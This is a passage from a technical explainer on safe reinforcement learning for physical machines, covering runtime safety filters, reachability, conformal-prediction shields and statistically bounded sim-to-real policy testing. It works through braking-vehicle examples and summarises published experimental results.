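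SOOPER has the opposite difficulty. If the prior policy causes more cost than expected, the estimate Q rises and the program switches to that policy earlier, so more evidence against the policy puts it in control more often. The rule has no third option, such as shutting the machine down.

An engineer can design the first trials so that a wrong assumption does little harm. A full stop from 5 m/s also uses all the available grip, but it needs only 4.2 m on the slipperiest road. With 17.5 m of free road, the vehicle would avoid a collision even if the brakes took 2.6 s to engage. Raising the speed in small steps also tests the model. With μ = 0.5 and the 0.3 s delay, the vehicle takes 4.0 m to stop from 5 m/s. A model that ignores the delay would estimate μ as 0.31 from that result and predict a 7.9 m stop from 7 m/s, but the vehicle actually stops in 7.1 m. The difference shows, before the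 first test at 10 m/s, that friction alone can't explain the results.

Slow tests give less protection against faults that grow with speed. If the brakes weaken as they heat up, the early stops will be short and consistent, and the first fast stop will be longer than we would predict from them.

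## Checking each action while the system runs

If the brakes weaken as they heat up, a policy that was safe in the morning may be unsafe by the afternoon. A *safety filter* (some papers call it a shield) repeats the safety check at every step while the machine is working:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state under every model still considered possible.
3. If all the predicted states lie in the *safe set*, the states from which some fallback can still prevent a failure, the machine carries out the action.
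4. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the fallback, such as full braking.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, μ lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and the filter checks every 0.1 s. With 18.5 m left, the filter allows the vehicle to coast for one step. At 17.5 m it brakes instead, because another step would leave less than the 17.0 m needed to stop on the slipperiest road. The filter works with any policy, even an untrained one, because every accepted action leads to a state where the fallback still works. But this holds only if the true dynamics are among the models, and it requires computing the safe set first.

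### Computing a safe set

The standard method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. It starts from a margin l(x), which is positive when state x is clear of failure and negative when the system has failed. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it is controlled as well as possible from x onwards. For a system that moves in discrete steps,

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over ξ of V(x′) }

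where u is the control input, ξ is the list of unknown parameters and x′ is the resulting next state. The minimum over ξ treats uncertainty as an opponent who sees the control input and then picks the worst parameters. The formula also takes the minimum with l(x), because a safe future can't undo a collision now. A program starts with V = l and applies the formula to every state until the values stop changing. The safe set contains the states where V is at least 0.

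In the braking example, l is the distance to the obstacle, and V is the distance left after a full stop on the slipperiest road. At 10 m/s, V is 0.5 m if the obstacle is 17.5 m away and −5.0 m if it is 12 m away.

The opponent can pick new parameters at every step, which amounts to assuming a rectangular uncertainty set. The computed safe set may therefore leave out states that are safe for every fixed value of the parameters. For example, if a driver's steering might be reversed, a test turn would not help, because the opponent could reverse the steering again afterwards.

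The main practical obstacle is the number of states. A grid with 100 points per variable needs 10,000 values of V for two variables (speed and distance), 100 million for four, and 10¹⁶ for eight. Storing 10¹⁶ values at four bytes each would take about 40 petabytes. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai cite a four-variable computation that took three days, and call exact computation intractable for more than five variables.

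### Updating the safe set during operation

Shih, Meier and Rai avoid the grid by computing V only for the current state. Before deployment, they use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a safety policy whose only goal is to stay away from danger. Its inputs are the state and the parameters, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm. While the robot runs, the program repeats these steps:

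1. Take the current best estimate of the parameters and a range around it, for example two standard deviations either way.
2. Simulate the safety policy from the current state for each of many parameter values in the range. The policy always receives the best estimate as its input, even when the simulation uses a different value.
3. Find the smallest margin in any of these simulations.
4. If it is at least a threshold ε, allow any action. Otherwise, use the safety policy.
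5. Observe the next state and update the estimate and its range by Bayesian linear regression.

The range starts wide and narrows as data arrive, so the vehicle could start braking later, as it could after the friction test in the previous section.

This method checks the current state but not the proposed action, so ε must cover any margin the action could use before the next check. With 17.5 m left, braking now would leave a margin of 0.5 m, but coasting for one more step uses 1 m. An ε of 1 m would be enough if the policy can only coast or brake.

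Shih and colleagues prove that the method never overestimates the true V over the simulated period if the range is a finite list of values that includes the true one. For a continuous range, they simulate finely spaced values and acknowledge that this loses the guarantee.

In one demonstration, a simulated car with a constant speed of 2.0 m/s had to steer around an obstacle to a goal. A filter that assumed a speed of 1.8 m/s turned too late and hit the obstacle. A filter that started with a range of 1.2–2.4 m/s and never updated it avoided the obstacle but turned so early that the car missed the goal. When the filter updated the range, the car reached the goal safely.

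Larger tests used simulated robot arms and a quadrotor. Whenever the filter allowed any action, the arms moved at random and the quadrotor flew down towards the obstacle, so there was no task reward to measure. The table gives the percentage of 200 trials, all started from difficult positions, that had no collision. The true mass was up to 10% or up to 30% below the nominal value.

| System | State variables | Nominal filter, 10% | Updated filter, 10% | Nominal filter, 30% | Updated filter, 30% | Time per check |
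|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 93 | 99 | 85 | 99.5 | 0.17 s |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 35.5 | 53 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 0.25 s |
| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 80.5 | 93.5 | 64.5 | 87 | not given |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 85 | 95 | 0.10 s |

Updating helped in every difficult case, but the three-link arm still collided in most trials at the larger error. Shih and colleagues explain that damping makes a good safety policy easier to learn, so weaknesses in that policy probably caused many of the collisions. From random starting positions, the two filters differed by at most five percentage points. The checks are also slow for a fast machine, since a vehicle at 10 m/s covers 2.5 m in 0.25 s.

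### Reading hidden parameters from recent transitions

Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, use a faster way to infer the dynamics. They assume that parameters such as friction and mass stay fixed during a run but differ between runs, and that the robot can't measure them directly. Their *function encoder* predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

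The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks trained in advance on data from many parameter settings, and they don't change during a run. Only the weights b₁ to b_k depend on the current dynamics. The program finds them by least squares from transitions observed in the current run, which requires solving only k equations. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so its behaviour can change without retraining.

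One function is enough to model the change in the braking vehicle's speed over 0.1 s. Let g₁ be −0.98 m/s during full braking and 0 while coasting, so that b₁ is μ. If the vehicle loses 0.48, 0.50 and 0.49 m/s in three full-braking steps, the fitted b₁ is 0.50. Coasting steps do not affect the fit, because every value of b₁ predicts them equally well.

### An error margin from past mistakes

The prediction may be wrong, so the shield needs an error margin. *Conformal prediction* derives one from earlier errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve. For a permitted failure probability δ, the program sorts the last t errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

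q = ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and δ = 0.02, q is 98, so the margin is the second-largest error. This works if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and has at least a 98% chance of being within the margin. With fewer than 49 past errors, no finite margin gives that guarantee.

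Errors from a moving machine are rarely exchangeable. For example, while the vehicle coasts, its predictions are accurate even if the estimate of μ is badly wrong, so the margin becomes small just before the first hard braking. Kwon and colleagues use *adaptive conformal prediction*, which adjusts the threshold as errors come in. This method can control how often errors exceed the margin over a long run, but it can't guarantee that the next error will stay within the margin.

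### How the shield selects an action

Kwon and colleagues describe safety by a margin ν, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If ν is so large that no action could bring it to zero in one step, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, draw N candidate actions from the policy.
3. Predict the next state for each candidate with the function encoder.
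4. Give each candidate the score ν(predicted next state) − 2LΓ. Γ is the conformal margin and L is the most that ν can change per unit of error. The factor 2 allows for errors in predicting both the robot and its surroundings.
5. Pick at random from the highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If no score is positive, use the candidate with the highest one.

The prediction covers only one step, so safety depends heavily on the choice of ν. If ν is the distance to the obstacle, a vehicle at 10 m/s may drive on until it is about 1 m away, when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The same test keeps the vehicle in the safe set if ν is the distance minus the stopping distance. Kwon and colleagues rely on training to prevent longer-term dangers, adding a bonus for actions with low expected future cost. For complex tasks, they suggest predicting several steps ahead.

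Their theorem limits the long-run share of steps that break a safety rule to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. If ε̄ is 0 and δ is 0.02, as in the experiments, up to 20 steps in every 1,000 may break the rule. If ε̄ is 0.1, the limit rises to 118. The theorem does not bound ε̄ below 1, so its guarantee is useful only if safe actions are nearly always available. It also assumes that ν changes smoothly and that the conformal margin covers errors in predicting the surroundings.

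The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Gravity and the other hidden parameters ranged from 0.25 to 1.75 in training, and from 0.1 to 0.25 or 1.75 to 2.5 in the final test, which also had more obstacles. Kwon and colleagues gave the competing algorithms the true parameters, while their own method had to infer them. Their method broke the safety rules less often than standard algorithms that earned high rewards, but its reward was modestly lower. Constrained Policy Optimization also broke few rules, but often failed to learn the task. Using the shield and the training bonus together worked better than using either alone.

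The shield ran its full check on 6% to 23% of steps, depending on the robot and task. Running time per episode ranged from 9% shorter to 14% longer than with an unshielded policy. Preparing the function encoder required a million recorded steps. None of the tests used a physical robot.

### Dyna-SAuR: staying where the model is reliable

The function encoder predicts a next state for any action, including actions unlike those in its data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter to avoid situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. The method, Dyna-SAuR, trains seven neural networks on real data to predict the next state, and treats the model as uncertain where their predictions differ too much. It then trains a filter inside the learned model, with a reward of 1 for every step that stays both safe and certain.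 A step that is unsafe or uncertain ends the simulated run with a reward of −100.

The filter divides the possible actions into an allowed side and a forbidden side. If the policy's action is forbidden, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. For a vehicle whose action ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), the filter might allow only actions of −0.8 or below. A further penalty discourages unnecessary restrictions.

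Once the filter is ready, the program trains the task policy with the filter on and collects 40,000 real steps. It adds these to the data and retrains the networks, the filter and the policy. As the data accumulate, the region where the networks agree grows and the filter can allow more actions.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without letting the pole tilt more than 0.42 radians (24°). Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The second task used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward on it as PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts a penalty for unsafe behavior. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the alternatives, but a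 method without safety measures earned more reward.

Dyna-SAuR took about 8 hours per run to train for the cart and 24 for the walker on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 3 and 26 hours for PPO-Lagrangian. The failure counts exclude the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needed before learning began. Eisele and colleagues collected this data, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, without safety constraints. They gave the other methods the same data or an equal number of uncounted steps. On a real walking robot, the initial data would have to come from an existing controller or a protected setting.

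On the cart, the one-step prediction error was small for every tested state and action that the program classed as certain. The reliable region was larger than the region classed as certain. On the walker, reward soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that expanding the certain region is harder with many state variables.

### Adjusting the level of caution

A filter can also become less cautious as it learns which environment it is in. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) trains a neural network to summarise recent transitions, rewards and costs in a short list of numbers, z, which the policy uses to adapt to the environment. A second network predicts the whole distribution of future cost, so the program can average only the highest costs. With a risk level η of 0.9, it averages the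 worst tenth of outcomes, which is CVaR with α = 0.1. With η = 0, it uses the ordinary mean.

When the policy proposes an action whose averaged cost exceeds the limit, the program adjusts the action in small steps meant to raise reward and lower cost. It stops when the predicted cost is within the limit or after a fixed number of steps, usually 5 or 15. It then moves the original action a fraction η of the way towards the adjusted one. At η = 0.25, the machine carries out a quarter of the correction, so the cost of its action may still exceed the limit even if the adjusted action's cost does not.

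The program starts with a high η and lowers it as the estimate of z improves. It uses simulations to estimate how large the error in z is likely to be after a given number of transitions, how much that error could increase the cost, and how much each value of η reduces the cost. The chosen η must reduce the cost by at least as much as the error could increase it. Han and Feng prove that a suitable η exists once the robot has collected enough transitions. The theorem does not give the number required, so it may not cover the first steps, when the estimate is worst.

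The method was tested in 64 new simulated environments. In the navigation task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10. In the driving task, an automated car in a line of traffic had to avoid getting dangerously close to its neighbours, with a cost limit of 20.

| Method | Navigation cost | Navigation reward | Driving cost | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
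| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| Nominal model | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |

Only Han and Feng's method met both limits. Most of the improvement came from inferring z. Without the adjustable risk level, the navigation cost was 10.1, just over the limit, and the reward was 54.2. Checking and adjusting an action took about 3.5 ms with 5 steps and 9.2 ms with 15, well within the 50 ms between control decisions.

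The theory assumes that the real environment lies within the range used for training, but the driving test went outside that range. The braking force was between 0.2 and 0.5 times its default, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 in training. The method still met the limit, though training and testing used the same simulator.

### When friction changes faster than the estimate

Suppose the vehicle has driven on dry asphalt for an hour, and the filter has estimated the friction coefficient μ as 0.7 with high confidence. At 10 m/s, it allows the vehicle to coast until it is about 7.3 m from an obstacle. The vehicle begins to brake at 8 m, but the rest of the road is icy, with μ = 0.3, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A faster estimator wouldn't have prevented this, because the ice doesn't affect any measurement until the vehicle reaches it.

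Conformal margins also change only after errors have occurred. With 999 past errors and δ = 0.02, the ordinary margin is the 20th-largest error. If the road becomes icy, the program must make 20 bad predictions before the margin fully reflects the change. At ten predictions per second, this takes 2 s, during which a coasting vehicle covers 20 m. An adaptive margin can respond sooner, but only after the first error.

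Sudden changes in the environment are a particular problem for Han and Feng's method, because η falls as data accumulate. The longer the vehicle has driven on dry asphalt, the less cautious it is when it reaches ice. Han and Feng assume a fixed environment and leave such changes to future work.

Dyna-SAuR does not estimate a separate μ for each road. If its data came from many roads and the state contained only speed and distance, the networks could all learn the average friction and model the differences between roads as random noise. Simulated stops would then resemble those on the patchy road in the background section, and the filter could brake too late on a road that is slippery throughout.

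An engineer can keep the range of μ wide enough to include any value the next stretch of road may have. Without advance information, such as a camera image or a temperature reading, this means keeping 0.3 in the range and returning to the 17.0 m rule.

### A fallback that shares the filter's error

A filter that intervenes as late as possible depends heavily on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the filter has the correct μ of 0.5 but omits the 0.3 s brake delay. It lets the vehicle coast until 10.2 m before the obstacle and then commands full braking. The brakes engage after another 3 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5.4 m/s. The check and the fallback fail together because both rely on a model with the same structural error.

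Shih and colleagues' method can fail in this way, since the safety policy receives the same parameter estimate that the filter uses. Their test with the damped arm included a mild version of the problem, because the filter always assumed a damping coefficient of 0.4, while the true value in the difficult trials was between 0.3 and 0.4. With the larger error in mass, the arm collided in 13% of trials. They did not run the same trials with the correct damping, so we can't tell how many of these collisions the wrong damping value caused.

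Conformal prediction has the advantage of measuring the model's actual errors, but its margin can still exclude errors that occur in every emergency stop. With the missing delay, the predicted speed is wrong by 0.49 m/s in each of the first three steps of braking. If the vehicle makes one stop in every 999 steps, these are only three errors out of 999. The margin with δ = 0.02 excludes the 19 largest errors, so it can exclude all three.

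A separate baseline policy helps only if the filter switches to it in time. SOOPER has such a policy, but a learned model still influences when the switch happens. In the braking example, an engineer could base the switching distance on measured stops. Stops from 10 m/s would give a distance of 13.2 m, including the delay, even if the engineer didn't know why the vehicle needed the extra distance.

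### When no action passes

With 12 m left at 10 m/s and μ between 0.3 and 0.8, no action passes the worst-case test, but a filter that refused them all would be useless. Full braking is still the best choice, and it avoids a collision 75% of the time if every μ in that range is equally likely.

The methods handle this situation differently. Shih and colleagues' filter uses its safety policy, and Kwon and colleagues' shield uses the highest-scoring candidate. Han and Feng's program stops after a fixed number of adjustments and carries out the partly corrected action. Dyna-SAuR's filter always allows some actions, even in states where all of them lead to failure, so having an allowed action doesn't mean the system is safe. The filter's training also produces an estimate of how long the system can avoid failure, which an engineer could use to trigger an alarm.

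Sometimes a safe action exists but isn't among the candidates the shield checks. Kwon and colleagues draw their candidates from the policy, which may rarely select full braking if it has learned to drive fast. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being full braking, a list of ten will omit it about 90% of the time. Adding full braking to every list would fix this.

The least bad action also depends on what the score measures. An action that minimises the probability of a collision may not minimise the speed of impact, and a distance margin alone is not enough to decide which matters more.

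An exact filter will always find a safe action if the system starts in the safe set and the set of models always contains the true one and never grows. If the filter finds no safe action, either one of these conditions has failed or its calculation was only approximate. For example, the filter may have let the vehicle come within 8 m because it estimated μ as 0.7, then lowered the estimate to 0.5, at which the vehicle needs 10.2 m to stop. An engineer who records each such event, along with the estimate and the measurements that preceded it, can look for the cause even when the vehicle stopped in time.

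## Testing a simulator-trained policy with real data

Records of a filter's interventions describe the policy that was running at the time. An engineer who wants to replace that policy with one trained in a simulator needs evidence about the new policy, preferably before it controls the real machine. More tests in the same simulator can't reveal effects the simulator omits, such as the brake delay.

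### A second simulator and a few real flights

A second simulator may not have the same errors as the one used for training. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a policy to fly a four-rotor drone between cylindrical obstacles. Their training simulator assumes that the drone reaches any commanded rotation rate instantly. They then ran the policy in Gazebo, which models flight in more detail, with PX4, the flight control software they later used on the real drone.

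Over 100 flights, the drone followed its target velocity almost as well in Gazebo as in the training simulator, with a tracking cost of 0.077 instead of 0.068. But its mean deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. An engineer who compared only the tracking costs would have missed the loss of safety. Tan and colleagues suspect that unmodelled noise and differences in the low-level controller caused the deeper intrusions, and they suggest training with slightly enlarged obstacles. A margin of 97.1 mm would have covered all 100 flights, but it doesn't allow for errors that Gazebo shares with the training simulator.

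On the real drone, they repeated a tenth of these flights without any intrusion. They then flew a circuit of 12 legs around four virtual cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m. Physical objects stood in for the cylinders. The drone reached all 12 goals but intruded by 8 cm on one leg. The two results are consistent, because if one flight in twelve intrudes, ten flights in a row will still avoid intrusion 42% of the time.

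### How much a clean record proves

After n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes ten trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that most robotics studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials. Even with no failures, 20 trials can rule out only failure rates above 14%, and 40 trials only those above 7%.

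The trials must also be a fair sample of the conditions the machine will meet. In the braking example, each road has a single fixed μ, so 300 stops on one road sample μ only once. If the vehicle would collide on a quarter of all roads, an engineer who picks one road at random has a 75% chance of seeing all 300 stops succeed.

When some trials fail, the decision should depend on the upper confidence limit for the failure rate, not on the observed rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports twelve tests in which between 4.0% and 4.9% of runs failed. The policy passed the seven tests with an upper limit below 5% and failed the other five, which had limits between 5.0% and 5.5%.

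In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish empirical evidence, such as a series of flights without a failure, from statistical evidence, which bounds a failure probability under stated assumptions. They note that empirical evidence may not cover rare cases, and that statistical evidence is invalid when its assumptions fail. Calculating a confidence limit on the failure probability from those flights gives statistical evidence, but only if the flights are independent and representative.

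### Pairing real and simulated trials

Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed to test a policy, even if the engineer doesn't trust the simulator. In SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, the engineer repeats each real trial in simulation and measures the average difference between the two results. Many additional simulated trials then give a more precise average, which SureSim corrects by this difference.

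Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated trials. The engineer repeats 40 of these trials, chosen at random, on the real arm. The simulated arm succeeds in 36 of the 40 and the real arm in 32, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

This helps if the simulator tends to succeed and fail in the same situations as the real arm. If the four extra failures are the only disagreements, the differences have a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the real results alone, so fewer real trials give the same precision. If the simulated failures are unrelated to the real ones, the variance rises to about 0.25 and the simulator makes the estimate less precise. The confidence interval remains valid in both cases. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials in their experiments, but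 they also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

SureSim still requires running the new policy on the real machine. If a failure could injure someone, the engineer needs evidence that the policy is safe before the first real trial.

### Reusing the baseline policy's data

*Off-policy evaluation* uses recordings of one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. Here the recordings come from the baseline policy, the controller already accepted as safe on the real system, and the new policy is called the *candidate*.

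Suppose a vehicle chooses once whether to brake or coast, and a near miss has a cost of 1. The baseline policy brakes with probability 0.8 and the candidate with probability 0.9. Near misses follow 10% of decisions to brake and 40% of decisions to coast, but the engineer doesn't know these rates. The baseline's expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

*Importance sampling* weights each recorded decision by the candidate's probability of making it divided by the baseline's. Braking gets a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and coasting gets 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

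| Baseline's decision | Cases in 1,000 | Near misses | Weight | Weighted near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 800 | 80 | 1.125 | 90 |
| Coast | 200 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |

The weighted total is 130 per 1,000 cases, so the candidate's expected cost is 0.13. A direct calculation gives the same answer: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13. The candidate never controlled the vehicle, and the calculation used no simulator. If the real brakes engage late, the recorded near misses already reflect the delay.

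Over several steps, the weights multiply. The probability of a run depends on both the policy and the dynamics, but the dynamics are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. If ρₜ is the product of the weights up to step t, then

candidate's expected cost = average over baseline runs of Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ cₜ

This version, called *per-decision* importance sampling, leaves out the weights of later actions because they can't affect a cost that has already occurred.

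The products can become extreme. A vehicle that brakes at all 100 such decisions gets a weight of about 130,000. The weights still average 1, but their standard deviation is about 21, compared with 0.9 after ten decisions. A few rare runs can therefore dominate the estimate.

The method also requires the baseline to sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. If the baseline never coasts, its recordings contain no near misses from coasting, so the estimate includes no risk from coasting.

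### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate of 0.13 could be too low by chance, so a safety decision needs a confidence bound. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh derived one for the expected return of a policy that has never run. Their method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), known as HCPI, uses such bounds to decide whether to adopt a new policy.

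HCPI uses a fifth of the recordings to choose one candidate policy and keeps the rest for a single safety test. Choosing the candidate on separate data avoids repeated safety tests, each of which would be another chance to accept an unsafe policy. If an engineer tests two unsafe policies on the same data, each with an error probability of δ, the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 2δ. If the candidate fails the test, HCPI returns no solution.

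Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. The first makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. In 100,000 trials on skewed data resembling weighted returns, it never made an error, although an error rate of 5% was allowed. The other two, a t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, give tighter bounds but rely on approximations. The bootstrap's error rate was close to 5%.

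A company that keeps improving its controller will run many tests. The original paper gave 2δ as the limit on the error probability over k rounds, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects it to kδ. With δ = 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

*PERRY* (2025) combines real recordings with synthetic data to calculate confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation.

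### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, apply off-policy testing to candidates trained in a simulator, with one error limit for an unlimited series of updates. Their method, Dejavu, works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the current baseline and with a penalty for moving far from it. Then freeze the candidate.
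2. Record runs of the baseline on the real system.
3. For each run, calculate X = Σₜ γᵗ min(ρₜ, ρ_max) cₜ, where ρ_max is a ceiling on the weights.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average of X, and add the largest discounted cost that could arise after the recording ends.
5. If the total is within the budget d, the candidate becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, collect more runs and check again, up to a fixed number.

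The ceiling in step 3, called *clipping*, keeps X within a known range, which the confidence bound requires. Dejavu also stops a test early if the candidate is unlikely to pass.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of runs chosen in advance. If the engineer checks it after every few runs and stops at the first favourable result, each check adds a chance of error. Tangri and Calliess use a *betting confidence sequence*, which remains valid no matter when the engineer stops.

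To test whether the average could be as high as m, the program plays an imaginary betting game. It first rescales X to a number Y between 0 and 1. It starts with a capital of K = 1 and bets that the results will be lower than m:

new K = K × (1 + λ(m − Y))

The program must choose the stake λ before it reads the next run's result. If the true average is m, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the program can reject m once its capital reaches 20. The upper bound is the highest average that it hasn't yet rejected.

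With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a run without cost multiplies the capital by 1.1, and a run with Y = 1 multiplies it by 0.6. The program needs 32 cost-free runs in a row to reject an average cost of 0.2. If one run has Y = 1, it needs 37 cost-free runs.

### Spreading the error budget over updates

Each test may wrongly accept an unsafe candidate, so Dejavu divides a total error probability α among future tests. The basic shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of α, and these fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests follow. With α = 7.5%, the first three shares are 3.75%, 1.25% and 0.625%.

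Later shares would soon become too small to be useful, so when a candidate passes, Dejavu reuses its error allowance for the next test. This doesn't raise the total, because if the candidate was safe, its test caused no error, and if it was unsafe, the series has already had its first failure. Dejavu also reserves part of each share for tests that follow a refusal. In a long series of successes, the allowance for each test approaches 4.8% instead of zero.

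After refusing a candidate, Dejavu tests the next one on the same recordings before collecting more. This is allowed only if nobody has used the recordings, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose the new candidate. An engineer breaks this condition by recalibrating the simulator with data from the current baseline, or by making the next candidate more cautious because the last one failed.

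### What the simulator still affects

The test uses only real runs and the two policies' action probabilities, so a bad simulator can't make an unsafe candidate look safe. It can still produce candidates that are unsafe or only just within the cost budget. The number of runs needed depends on the candidate's *slack*, which is the budget minus its real expected cost (ignoring clipping and costs after the recording ends).

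Two of the experiments used runs of 1,000 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and a ceiling of 2.72 on the weights, so X could be anywhere between 0 and 272. With a budget of 5, Tangri and Calliess's formula implies that a candidate with a real expected cost of 1 needs at least 530 runs, on average, to pass the first test. A candidate with a real expected cost of 3 needs at least 1,060, slightly more than the 1,024 allowed per test. Noisy costs or widely varying weights can raise these numbers.

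A simulator that underestimates costs therefore wastes real data, because more of its candidate policies fail the test or take a long time to pass. Overestimating costs doesn't reduce the slack, but it may make the policies needlessly cautious.

Showing that an accident rate is very low takes many more runs. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, with no discounting, and the engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that the candidate collides in fewer than one run in 1,000. With the same ceiling and the paper's limit on stakes, the test needs at least 16,000 baseline runs, even if none has a collision. Direct trials would need about 3,000 runs, but the untested candidate would be controlling the machine. The baseline runs may add little expense if the machine is already in use.

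### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, each with a second simulation in place of the real system. In the first, a running robot had to stay below 3.21 m/s. In the second, a small robot had to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazards. In the third, a program had to cross a frozen lake on a 4 by 4 grid without stepping on icy tiles.

The training simulators were deliberately too optimistic. The "real" robots had motors 10–30% stronger than in training, and less damping. The robot avoiding hazards also carried out each action one step late, a delay the training simulator left out. On the lake, moves succeeded 30–40% of the time, compared with 50% in training.

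Each method started from the same safe policy and ran with 20 random seeds. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which learned directly on the "real" system, earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limit. HCPI was safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators, was also safe. Dejavu stayed within its error limit on all three tasks and earned the most reward of the safe methods.

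The limit was a 10% chance that any policy in the series would exceed the budget, made up of 7.5% for the updates and 2.5% for the first policy. Twenty seeds can't confirm such a limit, because even with no violations, a true rate of 14% would remain plausible. HCPI used an error probability of 7.5% for each test, so its combined limit would pass 100% after 14 tests.

Dejavu also needed a lot of data, averaging 9.6 million steps for the running robot, 8.7 million for the robot avoiding hazards and 0.8 million on the lake. At 20 steps a second, 9.6 million steps would take 133 hours. SPiDR's final training used no "real" data, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty by trying several values on the "real" system and didn't count those trials.

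### When clipping hides cost

The proof assumes that the weights never reach the ceiling. If they do, clipping lowers X and can make the estimated cost of a high-cost candidate too low. In the one-decision example, nine brakings in a row are enough to raise the weight above 2.72. Runs with high weights are more likely under the candidate than under the baseline, so clipping can understate costs caused by the candidate's new behaviour.

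Tangri and Calliess detect the problem by measuring the average weight after clipping, which should be 1. It was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the robot avoiding hazards and 0.98 on the lake. The assumption therefore failed on all three tasks, so the theorem does not strictly cover these experiments.

If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, the paper's formula would allow the estimate to understate the running robot's cost by up to 20, four times its budget. This is a worst case, since less weight is probably missing early in a run, when costs are discounted least, and clipping hides cost only in runs that incur some. Separate measurements suggest that the policies Dejavu deployed were safe, but an engineer with a real machine would have to run the candidate policy to get such measurements.

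The penalty in step 1 keeps the weights small by keeping the candidate close to the baseline, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Even a divergence of 0.001 per step gives the logarithm of the weight a standard deviation of about 1.4 after 1,000 steps, while the logarithm of the ceiling is 1. Larger policy changes therefore have to be spread over many updates.

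### What the baseline data cannot show

Suppose the baseline always brakes at least 17.0 m before an obstacle. A candidate that waits until 12 m can't pass a valid test based on any number of the baseline's recordings, because the baseline never coasts that close. A baseline that sometimes coasted to 12 m would provide the data, but it would already be taking the risk. Off-policy testing avoids new risks during data collection, whereas methods that explore from a safe prior policy let the machine try new actions within a limit on total safety penalties.

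The first baseline must also be safe. Dejavu can check this with the baseline's own runs, but the machine has to carry them out before the check is complete.

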